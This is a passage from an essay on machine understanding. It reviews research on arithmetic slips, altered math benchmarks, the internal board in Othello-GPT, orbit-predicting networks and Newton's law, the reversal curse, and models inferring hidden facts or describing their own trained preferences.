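Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who gets lost in a very long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a wrong sum can mean that the learner lacks the rule or that it has the rule and misapplied it. Barman and colleagues expect a learner that has the rule to get gradually worse as numbers grow, because of memory limits, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the rule is missing. This is a reasonable guide, though Qwen3-0.6B's improvement shows that a collapse can also come from how a network reads its input.

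A more direct check is to give the same learner the same problem in another form. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 solve school problems in three ways: with written working, with a single program that did the calculation, and with a program written one step at a time. In one problem, a man has three remaining pen pals, who each send him two five-page letters a week. He answers each letter with one of the same length and takes six minutes a page, so he spends three hours a week writing. The model got this right every time with written working or a single program, but answered six hours all eight times when it wrote its program step by step. Since the model could clearly solve the problem, making the same error every time does not prove that a learner lacks the rule.

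Even this check assumes that the learner is following plus, since only then can an answer count as a slip. Kripke likewise argued that whether a calculating machine has broken down or is faithfully computing some stranger operation depends on what somebody meant it to compute. The designers and users of language models certainly mean plus. That determines which answers are correct, but as Barman and colleagues note, it does not determine what ability produces them.

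### Altered school problems

Much of the public argument over whether language models can reason about arithmetic has concerned GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. The problems and their answers have been online for years, so models may have been trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. According to Kutakh's summary, scores differed by up to 15% from those on the originals, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but was not. They took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

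Those figures describe the models of 2024. In Kutakh's experiment, which used 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost very little:

| Method | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written working | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Program written step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% |

The programs gave no detectable advantage, presumably because the model already handles sums of this size. If a program does the adding, a right answer shows that the model knew what to add but gives little evidence of whether it can add. As Kutakh acknowledges, the altered problems were also public before the model's training ended, so it may have seen some of them.

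Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, tested 34 models on harder problems, from secondary school and competitions, that had been reworded without changing the numbers. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed, while one model with 1.5 billion weights lost more than 11 percentage points. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added irrelevant sentences to the 100 problems on which *GSM-Symbolic* is based. On a score that weights heavily altered problems more, o4-mini got 97%, compared with 98% on the originals, and the older gpt-4o-mini got 68%, compared with 89%.

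Stranger alterations can still cause large losses. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests models on competition problems transformed in 13 ways, some of which distort the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. The average doesn't show whether the model failed at the mathematics or at recovering the question from the distorted text.

Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable. When essential information was missing, all four models in the study flagged this at least 92% of the time. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, such as someone working thirty hours in a day, three of the four flagged it in only 7 or 8% of cases and mostly just calculated an answer. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, but the models still flagged missing information under the same prompt. The three models failed because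 they lacked, or did not use, a sense of when a sum does not sensibly apply, not because their arithmetic was faulty.

### When the answer key is at fault

A model can also lose marks because the test is wrong. Changing a problem can introduce such errors because, as *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out, new numbers usually require a new answer. One of the altered problems in Kutakh's experiment concerns Pat, whose flower bed is 111 feet long. Each flower is a foot across, and Pat has to leave "1.5 feet between every plant". She already has 17 flowers, and more cost $6 each. The answer key gives her spending as $342. The model answered about $162 whichever method it used. Kutakh suggests that it fundamentally misunderstood the problem, but allows that the problem itself may be to blame.

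The key allows 1.5 feet per plant, which gives 74 plants, 57 of them new. But that leaves only six inches between flowers that are a foot wide. If each plant takes up one foot and is followed by a 1.5-foot gap, 44 plants fit, 27 of them new, and the cost is $162. Strictly, the last plant needs no gap after it. Forty-five plants and 44 gaps fill exactly 111 feet, so Pat should buy 28 plants for $168. The model's answer is much closer to this than the key's is.

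An example that Kirtane and colleagues print has a similar fault. The original problem is about two dog walkers, one with 16 dogs and one with 12, who can pass dogs to each other. In the reworded version Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies has to come out the same whether she acquires 4*y* more first editions or he gives her *y* of his signed copies. The key gives *y* = 5, from

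(16 + 4*y*)/12 = (16 + *y*)/(12 − *y*).

But a signed copy is not necessarily a first edition. If Bob's gift leaves Alice with 16 first editions, the right-hand side becomes 16/(12 − *y*), and *y* is 8. A careful reader could give that answer and be marked wrong. The researchers checked their variations by hand, so such faults are easy to miss. When a strong model loses only a point or two on altered problems, someone should read the problems it got wrong before blaming the model.

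### People use shortcuts too

People don't add by just one method either. To add 99 and 47, many people add 100 to 47 and subtract 1. Most know by heart that 8 and 7 make 15, and everybody sometimes forgets to carry. If rules of thumb and slips showed that a language model does not know how to add, they would seem to show the same about people.

This reply succeeds against anyone who argues from the shortcuts alone. A person who uses shortcuts usually also has a procedure to fall back on. If she doubts her answer to 99 + 47, she can write the numbers in columns, and given enough time she can do the same for 35-digit numbers. She can often find the column where she made a mistake, and she will accept the correction. Nikankin and colleagues' findings don't rule out a language model that also has both shortcuts and a procedure. A single column never adds up to more than 9 + 9 + 1, or 19, so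 rules of thumb that work only for small numbers could supply each step of a method that works for numbers of any size, provided the model writes the steps down and uses them.

On present evidence, the reply fails for Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off. Written working helps a person with a sum too long to do in her head, but it made the model less accurate. The model got 14% of 35-digit sums right when asked for a brief plan and a step-by-step calculation, compared with 26% when it simply gave the answer.

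## Othello: a network that tracks a board it was never shown

The language models in the addition experiments had trained on so much text that nobody could say exactly which sums were new to them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues avoided this problem in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by training a network from scratch on the board game Othello.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every trapped disc then changes colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

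Because discs change colour so often, a list of moves doesn't show directly who holds which square. For example, the opening moves "C5, C6" change the colour of the disc on D5 twice. Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black's move to C5 traps the disc on D5 between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White's move to C6 then traps it between white discs on C6 and E4, so it turns white again.

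Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights. It receives only a list of moves and has to predict the next move. It has a separate symbol for each of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc, and nothing in its input shows that B4 is next to C4, or that there is a board at all. The training data were 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Because the choices were random, the best the network could do was give all the legal moves high scores.

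On new games, the network's highest-scoring move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version that Li and colleagues trained on about 110,000 games by tournament players predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate on sequences missing from its training data was still only 0.02%. Some positions in the excluded games can also arise from a different order of moves, but a network that had stored only lists of moves couldn't use this overlap, because its input doesn't include positions.

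### Reading the board from the network's activity

A program could predict legal moves from a large number of statistical associations between moves, without keeping track of the board. Li and colleagues therefore used probes to look for the board inside the network. After each move, every layer of the network produces a list of 512 numbers. A probe predicts from this list whether a given square is empty, black or white.

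The best probes of the trained network got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got at least 25.4% wrong on a network with random weights. Even random weights preserve some information about which squares the players have used, so it isn't surprising that these probes did better than always answering "empty", which is wrong about 47% of the time. The lower error on the trained network shows that training added information about the position to the network's activity.

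These probes were themselves small two-layer networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe, rather than the network, may therefore have computed the board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the worry with a climate model. A suitable program might find jet streams in the model's numbers even if none of the model's variables stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say the model understands jet streams.

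A linear probe makes this less of a worry because it can compute very little itself. It only multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that this was because the probes were trained to detect black and white discs, while the network codes discs as "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty.

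A little algebra explains the gap. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

*c* = *m* × *t*.

A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the network contains both. The network's encoding of discs as mine or theirs also suits the game, because a single rule then covers both players: a move is legal if it traps their discs between the new disc and one of mine.

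*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the probing and compared the results with a baseline, which was how much of the board one can predict without working out any changes of colour. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below this baseline, so knowing where players had placed discs was enough to explain its success. The linear probe for mine and theirs scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This supports the claim that the network tracks changes of colour, but only when discs are labelled as mine and theirs rather than black and white.

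### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, both teams edited the network's internal representation of the board and checked whether its predictions changed to match the edited board.

After Black opens with C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter changes the network's activity so that the probe reports a white disc on E5 instead of a black one. On that board, White could no longer play E6, but could play B5 or C3. If the network uses its internal board, its score for E6 should fall and its scores for B5 and C3 should rise, even though the list of moves is still only "C5".

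Li and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of this kind, each changing the disc on one square. They took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves in the altered position, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. In positions that can arise in a real game, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered position. After they changed the internal board, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors.

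Half of the tests used positions that no legal game can reach. The example above is one of these, because after Black's first move there are always four black discs and one white, never three and two. In the impossible positions, the change reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have stored the right answers from its training games, so this result is strong evidence that it works out legal moves at least partly from the internal board.

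Li and colleagues changed the activity by many small adjustments, guided by their probes, until the probes reported the new position. Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition in each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where *x* is the layer's list of numbers, *d* is the direction that a linear probe associates with, say, "mine" on E5, and α sets the size of the change. This left 0.10 errors on average when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they removed a disc. Both teams had to make the change in several layers, probably because later layers otherwise recover the real position from information in earlier ones.

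Beckmann and Queloz recount Li's comparison of the network to a crow that hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts to call out legal moves itself. The players look at its perch and find seeds in a grid that matches their board. The match could be a coincidence, or the result of a habit unrelated to the crow's calls. But if the players rearrange the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it is hard to deny that the crow uses the seeds to keep track of the game.

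### Later networks, and a new task

Other researchers have found representations of the board in different networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in very similar ways. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work found a linear code for the board even in transformers with a single layer, though the code was clearer in deeper ones. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on games with different rules, and trained some of the networks on a mixture of two games. Linear probes could still classify squares as mine, theirs or empty for each game, though less accurately in the networks trained on a mixture.

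*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position. If a network relies on the position, then after a little training on a new task it should tend to give the same answer for two lists that end in the same position, though it may give different answers when the positions differ. The researchers took networks that had learned Othello, trained them a little further on randomly generated answers, and looked at how they extended those answers to other games. The networks made almost only legal moves in Othello, but they did not use the board to generalise on the new tasks.

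This doesn't contradict the interventions, which show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict legal moves. A network can use information for one purpose without using it for others, much as most people who had read the story of the general and the fortress didn't apply it to the tumour problem until they got a hint. But this does count against describing the network as having a general-purpose model of the game, one that a person could use to answer any question about the position.

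### Many local rules

The experiments with probes and interventions do not show how the network works out the board. A person would probably start from the previous position, place the new disc, look along each line for trapped discs and turn them over. This single procedure works everywhere on the board.

The network seems to do something messier. Beckmann and Queloz describe research from 2024 that examined individual neurons and found many rules that apply only to small parts of the board. One neuron becomes active if someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the internal board towards "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4. It does nothing for the same pattern in other columns. It also responds regardless of who holds B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct for it. Some neurons detect particular arrangements of discs that make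 one particular move legal. Others mainly respond to how many moves the players have made, which could help because, for example, moves at the edge of the board are more likely to be legal late in the game.

The network also doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the internal board was first completely right with the layer at which the predicted moves were. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly so towards the end. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so simpler methods may be enough. The result was the same when they checked only the squares that made the moves legal. But the network still made some use of the board. When they changed the internal board in the second half of the game, the average number of errors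 still fell from 1.988 to 0.112.

The network can follow local rules and still have an internal model, which is a state that mirrors relations in the thing a system deals with and affects what the system does. The internal board meets this definition however the network computes it. Similarly, a clerk might keep an accurate map of a city's roadworks by following hundreds of separate instructions, such as "if the office in the north calls, cross out the bridge". Drivers could still use the map, and a mistake on it would send them the wrong way.

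The network's design also rules out the method a person would use, which is to update the board one move at a time. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, and at any layer it can use only what earlier layers have computed about previous moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating move by move would take 60 layers for the longest game, one per move, and this network has eight. It therefore has to compute the current position from the whole list of moves in a few steps. So the lack of a step-by-step procedure is only weak evidence that the network failed to find a simpler method that was available to it.

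The local rules matter more for what one can expect of the network. Under Freeborn's conditions, they make it less clear that the network is a short description of the game, even though its internal board tracks the real one. Someone who has learned one procedure for turning over trapped discs can use it on a ten-by-ten board, but a network with a separate rule for column 4 has no rule to apply to a column that wasn't in its training. If each rule works only in a small part of the board, success in one place is weaker evidence of success in another. Beckmann and Queloz draw a similar conclusion about language models in general, which they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. They think this weakens the case for trusting a model based on its record, because the record doesn't show whether a general method or a collection of shortcuts produced it.

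### What tracking a board leaves out

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) accept that networks may track the state of things and how it changes, but deny that this amounts to understanding things as people do. They leave open whether AI systems could understand in some other way.

Their main example comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In it, a computer made of falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets it up to test 641, and a certain domino, which would fall if the machine found a divisor, stays standing. The explanation is that 641 is prime. No list of standing and fallen dominoes contains that fact, so an observer who tracks every domino can correctly say that none of its neighbours fell, and none of theirs, without explaining the outcome.

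In Othello, a disc in a corner never changes colour. The opponent can't trap it, because no line through a corner has squares on both sides of it. A player who understands the game knows this. A network that tracks the board could correctly represent, after each move, that the disc still belongs to the same player, but this wouldn't show that the network has grasped that the disc can never change colour.

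One could reply that a richer internal model might also track facts such as "this disc is safe" or "641 is prime." Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this and answer that if a world model can include any abstract idea, the claim that understanding consists in having one explains little and is hard to test. This seems right about the general claim, but a particular claim, such as that a network tracks which discs are safe, is easy to test. Researchers could train a probe to tell safe discs from unsafe ones, compare it with a probe given only the locations of the corners, and then intervene on what they find.

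The domino example also works because the observer tracks the wrong level of detail. The disc positions are the right level for determining which moves are legal, and there is no deeper fact, comparable to 641 being prime, that the network has missed. Gupta and Pruthi's objection applies much better to the question of why a move is good.

They also cite the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that most people who want to understand a proof want to know why its steps come in that order, as well as whether each one is correct. Similarly, an observer can check that every move in an Othello game is legal without knowing why Black gave up six discs on one side of the board to gain a corner five moves later. Othello-GPT's training required only legal moves, and there was no reason behind the order of the moves in its random training games.

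### Concepts, states and principles

Whether the network understands anything therefore depends on what kind of understanding we mean. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels, each tied to a kind of structure researchers can look for inside a network.

At the lowest level, which they call conceptual understanding, a network has a single internal feature that responds to the same thing in many forms. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they strengthened it, the model described itself as the bridge. The next level, understanding of the state of the world, connects features into facts. These may be fixed, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or the network may have to update them as things change. At the highest level, principled understanding, a network has replaced separate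 facts with a compact method that produces them all. Their main example is the clock arithmetic network that uses rotations.

Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT at the middle level and treat it as their main example of a network that updates its facts, which fits the evidence well. The network meets the requirement for concepts to some degree, since it uses the same direction for "mine on B4" across the many lists of moves that leave such a disc there. But the probes find a separate direction for each square, which doesn't show that the network has a general concept of "my disc" that applies anywhere on the board, as a player does. Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for neighbouring squares tend to lie close together, forming a rough picture of the board. They add that nobody has shown that the network uses this arrangement, and that Li and colleagues found a weaker, more jumbled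 version of it even with probes that had not learned from a trained network.

The local rules count against placing the network at the highest level. If it applied one method for finding trapped discs to every line, it would have a principle in much the same sense as the clock network does. The rules researchers have found so far look more like a large set of special cases that together produce an accurate board.

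Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, in *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation* (2023), offer a list of indicators instead of levels: reliable performance under varied conditions, task-relevant information, and a well-structured representation of that information. Othello-GPT does well on all of these. It rarely predicts an illegal move, even in openings missing from its training. Its internal representation records whose disc is whose, which matters for legality, and a weighted sum is enough to read it.

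The clock network would also do well on Tamir and Shech's list, so the list doesn't distinguish keeping accurate track of a situation from having found the principle behind it. But the list explicitly counts performance as evidence, whereas Beckmann and Queloz's levels concern internal structure. A network could represent the board very accurately and still predict badly because it used that representation poorly.

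### Legal moves and winning moves

However much the network understands, there is no evidence that it wants to win. Li and colleagues did not train it to win. Its training games were random, so a terrible move was as likely as a brilliant one, and predicting either was equally correct. Like the clock network, it receives no information about what success is worth, so an experimenter has nothing to devalue. Tolman and Honzik's rats also learned their maze before they had a use for it, but they were hungry, so they already wanted food.

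The version trained on tournament games is a harder case, because the players in those games were trying to win. Li and colleagues measured how much each square on the internal board affected the network's top prediction. In the network trained on random games, almost always only the squares that made the move legal mattered. In the one trained on tournament games, many other squares mattered too, including some far from the move. They take this as a sign that the tournament network had learned to make strategically good moves.

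The network may have learned a lot about how good players play, but predicting the moves of someone who is trying to win doesn't require trying to win. Suppose the rules changed so that the player with *fewer* discs won. A person playing to win would start giving discs away as soon as they heard about the change. The network's only input is a list of moves, so nobody could tell it about the new rule, and it would go on predicting the moves that used to win.

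## Orbits, reversed facts and unstated rules: using what was learned in a different task

Someone who has learned a city's streets by driving a bus can usually also give directions, sketch a map or find a way round a closed bridge. The networks that had learned Othello were less versatile. They did not use the board when researchers trained them to extend random answers from some games to others. Keyon Vafa and colleagues describe this test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, along with a similar one on a network that predicts the orbits of planets.

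Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let him predict positions very accurately, but it did not explain the orbits or help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and a law about force:

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides and falling stones. So a network could predict orbits as well as Kepler did without having anything like Newton's law.

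### From positions to forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system was represented as a list of 1,000 positions, and the network learned to predict the next position. On new systems, its average squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stopped moving.

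The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on a new task. They gave it the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the force everywhere else. The arrows should all have pointed at the sun and grown longer as a planet came closer, but the network's arrows did neither reliably. A much simpler program, which received the true positions, velocities and masses and looked up the two most similar labelled cases, predicted the forces well. The labels were therefore sufficient for a learner that already described the situation in the right terms.

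In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A search program then looked for a formula that matched the network's predictions. It did this for five samples, which the researchers call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula that fits the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
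| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. When the search program worked from the simpler program's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network has rules of thumb for particular tasks, and behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample.

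The last part of that conclusion goes too far. Each "galaxy" was a random selection of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so it can hardly have used a different law for each selection. More likely, its predictions followed no simple formula, and the search program, which could use sines, cosines and exponentials, returned whichever formula it found that fit each selection best. This is still evidence against the idea that the network had learned Newton's law.

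The larger experiment also has a complication. A planet's own mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path. Force equals mass times acceleration, so

m₁a = G m₁m₂/r², and therefore a = G m₂/r².

The planet's mass cancels out, and when the sun barely moves, a list of positions contains almost no information about that mass. The simpler program received the masses directly. The network could learn about them only from two labelled forces per test orbit, which the researchers had included in the fine-tuning data.

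But this can't explain all of the network's failures. For our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move enough that their masses can be worked out from their paths. The formula for that network's predictions was m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

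### What prediction preserves

Results from the Othello networks suggest why this happens. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on random answers, they tended to treat two different positions alike if both allowed the same legal moves. Other networks, fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board, often produced boards with some discs wrong but the same legal moves. Training a network to predict legal moves rewards it only for distinctions that affect those moves, so it does little to preserve other distinctions. Similarly, training a network to predict planets' positions does little to make it work out their masses.

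The ability also depended on how complicated the situation was. In another test, a simulated walker moved along a line with two to five positions. The networks used the walker's position well when the line had few positions, and less well as the number grew. MIT's article about the study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, likewise reports that the ability declined quickly as the examples became more complex.

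Yet a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves could reuse some of what it learned in some new tasks. It identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves.

### Language models with ten forces

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models of the time. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. Each prompt described a planet orbiting a sun, listed 450 positions and gave a number for ten of them. The models had to fill in the other 440 numbers. They were not told that the numbers were forces.

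In the example they print, the planet is about 27.0 astronomical units from the sun early on (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and the number there is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. By the last position the distance has fallen to 25.6. Anyone who guessed that the numbers were gravitational forces could fill in the last one:

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0/25.6)² ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor. All three could surely have recited Newton's law, so they lacked the idea of using it here. Like the people who had read about the general and the fortress, they may have needed only a hint. A second prompt that mentioned forces would have shown how much of the difficulty was in noticing that the law applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what newer models would do.

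### Whether the test damages what it measures

Fine-tuning a network to find out what it knows also changes the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this explains the failure with forces. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and trained a linear probe to predict the force from the network's activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe that worked directly from the positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions of the force had a correlation of 0.05.

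They compared the network before and after fine-tuning and found that information about speed and distance had faded from its deeper layers, while information about mass remained. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the experiment on our solar system, whose planets share one sun. It fits the larger experiment less well, because there Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass from half to five times the sun's.

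The probe did not recover Newton's law exactly either. Its average error was about 25%, even though Internò and colleagues had picked the layer that did best on those same 50 test sets. The formula they extracted from its readings contains 1/r² plus an extra term that depends on distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to predict simulated supernovae but did so badly. When a probe was used to estimate the energy of the gas from such a network, the average error was 140%. After full fine-tuning the error was 18%, presumably because the fine-tuning itself had taught the network to estimate the energy.

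These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues. A probe tests whether the network contains information about the force, while fine-tuning on a few examples tests whether the network uses that information when it learns something new. Neither method shows whether the network uses the force to predict positions. Showing that would take an intervention like the ones on Othello-GPT's internal board.

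### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, look for the cause in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the symbols formed only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances this inaccurately will struggle with a law that depends on them.

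They therefore trained smaller networks on coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding a little noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors. The networks still did not represent force precisely. What they represented also depended on how many earlier positions they received. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

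Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration. Two times the current position minus the previous one is where the planet would go if nothing pulled on it, and the last term is the effect of the sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something equivalent to that pull. One that sees a hundred can fit a curve through them and continue it.

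The Keplerian network also predicted better over long stretches, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. So better prediction does not necessarily bring a network closer to learning Newton's laws. Fitting an ellipse is a good general method for predicting orbits, and it is a shortcoming only if someone later wants to use the network to work out forces.

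The earlier study tested how the network adapts to new tasks, but Liu and colleagues describe it as showing that forces do not appear in the network's internal representations. They did not run the adaptation test on their own networks. All their simulated planets orbited the same star, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position. They speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better in unfamiliar situations, but have not shown this.

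Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did test adaptation. They trained some orbit networks on positions relative to the star and also trained them to predict how their own internal state for a planet would change as the planet moved. Then they fine-tuned each network with 25 labelled forces per orbit. The agreement between predicted and true force directions (1 for a perfect match, 0 for a right angle) averaged 0.544 with the added training, compared with 0.337 with ordinary training. The improvement appeared in 13 of 16 cases and largely remained when they doubled the star's mass.

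Arrows that were always 57 degrees off would score 0.544. That is a large error for a network that receives the positions of both bodies, since the force points from one to the other. The comparison uses only one training run for each design, but it suggests that what a network can reuse depends partly on how it learned, not just on how well it predicts.

### Facts that work in only one direction

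A model can also use a fact about a person in one task but not another. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on sentences about invented people, such as one stating that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in only one order, with either the name or the description first. GPT-3 did well when a question followed the trained order, with up to 97% correct for facts that began with the description. When the question reversed the order, it got almost nothing right, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

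They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because people write far more about who Tom Cruise's mother is than about who her son is. The invented facts avoid this problem because the researchers controlled every sentence about them.

The models could make the inference, since they could easily say who directed the film when the sentence about Barrington was in the prompt. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the same facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Some tests used nonsense words so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. It generally handled reversals and simple deductions better when the facts were in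 the prompt, but fine-tuning could also support reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of related knowledge.

They also found that models did much better when the fine-tuning data included conclusions drawn from the facts. A model can write out these conclusions when it has the facts in its prompt, and researchers can then add them to the training data. In a later paper, Lampinen and other colleagues compare the original failure to a lack of latent learning, the ability shown by the rats that Tolman began feeding late in the maze experiment.

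The 2023 finding is a poor guide to what a current system can answer. Its figures describe models that companies have since replaced several times. Golovneva and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on text in both normal and reversed order can largely remove the problem. Models that learn to fill gaps anywhere in a text, instead of always predicting the next word, also tend to show a smaller difference between the two directions. A chatbot that can search the web puts the relevant sentence in its own prompt. Asking a current system about Tom Cruise's mother is also no longer much of a test, because she has become the standard example of the problem.

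People also find some things easier to recall in one direction. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and language learners often recognise foreign words they couldn't produce. We still say that these people know the alphabet. But a person who has just learned that Barrington directed a film can usually name the director when asked, and GPT-3 was trained on thirty different wordings of each fact.

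### A city known only by its distances

In other experiments, fine-tuned models used what they had learned in new tasks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance between familiar cities and a place identified only by a label, such as City 50337. Afterwards, the models could often answer that City 50337 was Paris, or answer questions that depended on this, such as which country it was in.

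The distance from one known city puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle, distances from two cities usually leave two possible points, and a third distance shows which one is right. These distances were in separate training examples. At the test, the model did not have the examples in its prompt and could not work out the answer in writing, so it had to combine the distances during training. The researchers used several hidden cities, so a model that always guessed Paris would have failed.

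The other tasks had the same form. After training on individual coin flips, models could report whether a coin was biased. After training on pairs of numbers *x* and *f*(*x*), they could often write a definition of the function and compute its inverse. Success varied widely across tasks, and the smaller model did worse, especially with complicated rules. The models generally did worse when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead of training on them.

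This result and the seemingly opposite one from Berglund and Lampinen come from different kinds of task. A model that has worked out that *f* adds 5 can reverse the rule for any number. No rule connects Daphne Barrington with her film, so a model asked to name her from the film can only recall the pair. Recall is easy when the prompt contains the one sentence that states the fact, but a model given a hundred distances in its prompt still has to solve a geometry problem.

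### Models that describe their own choices

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices between options such as a guaranteed small sum and a chance of a much larger one. The right answer was always the riskier option, but the training examples never called it risky or described the model. When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it chose words like "bold". It also gave itself a high score for willingness to take risks.

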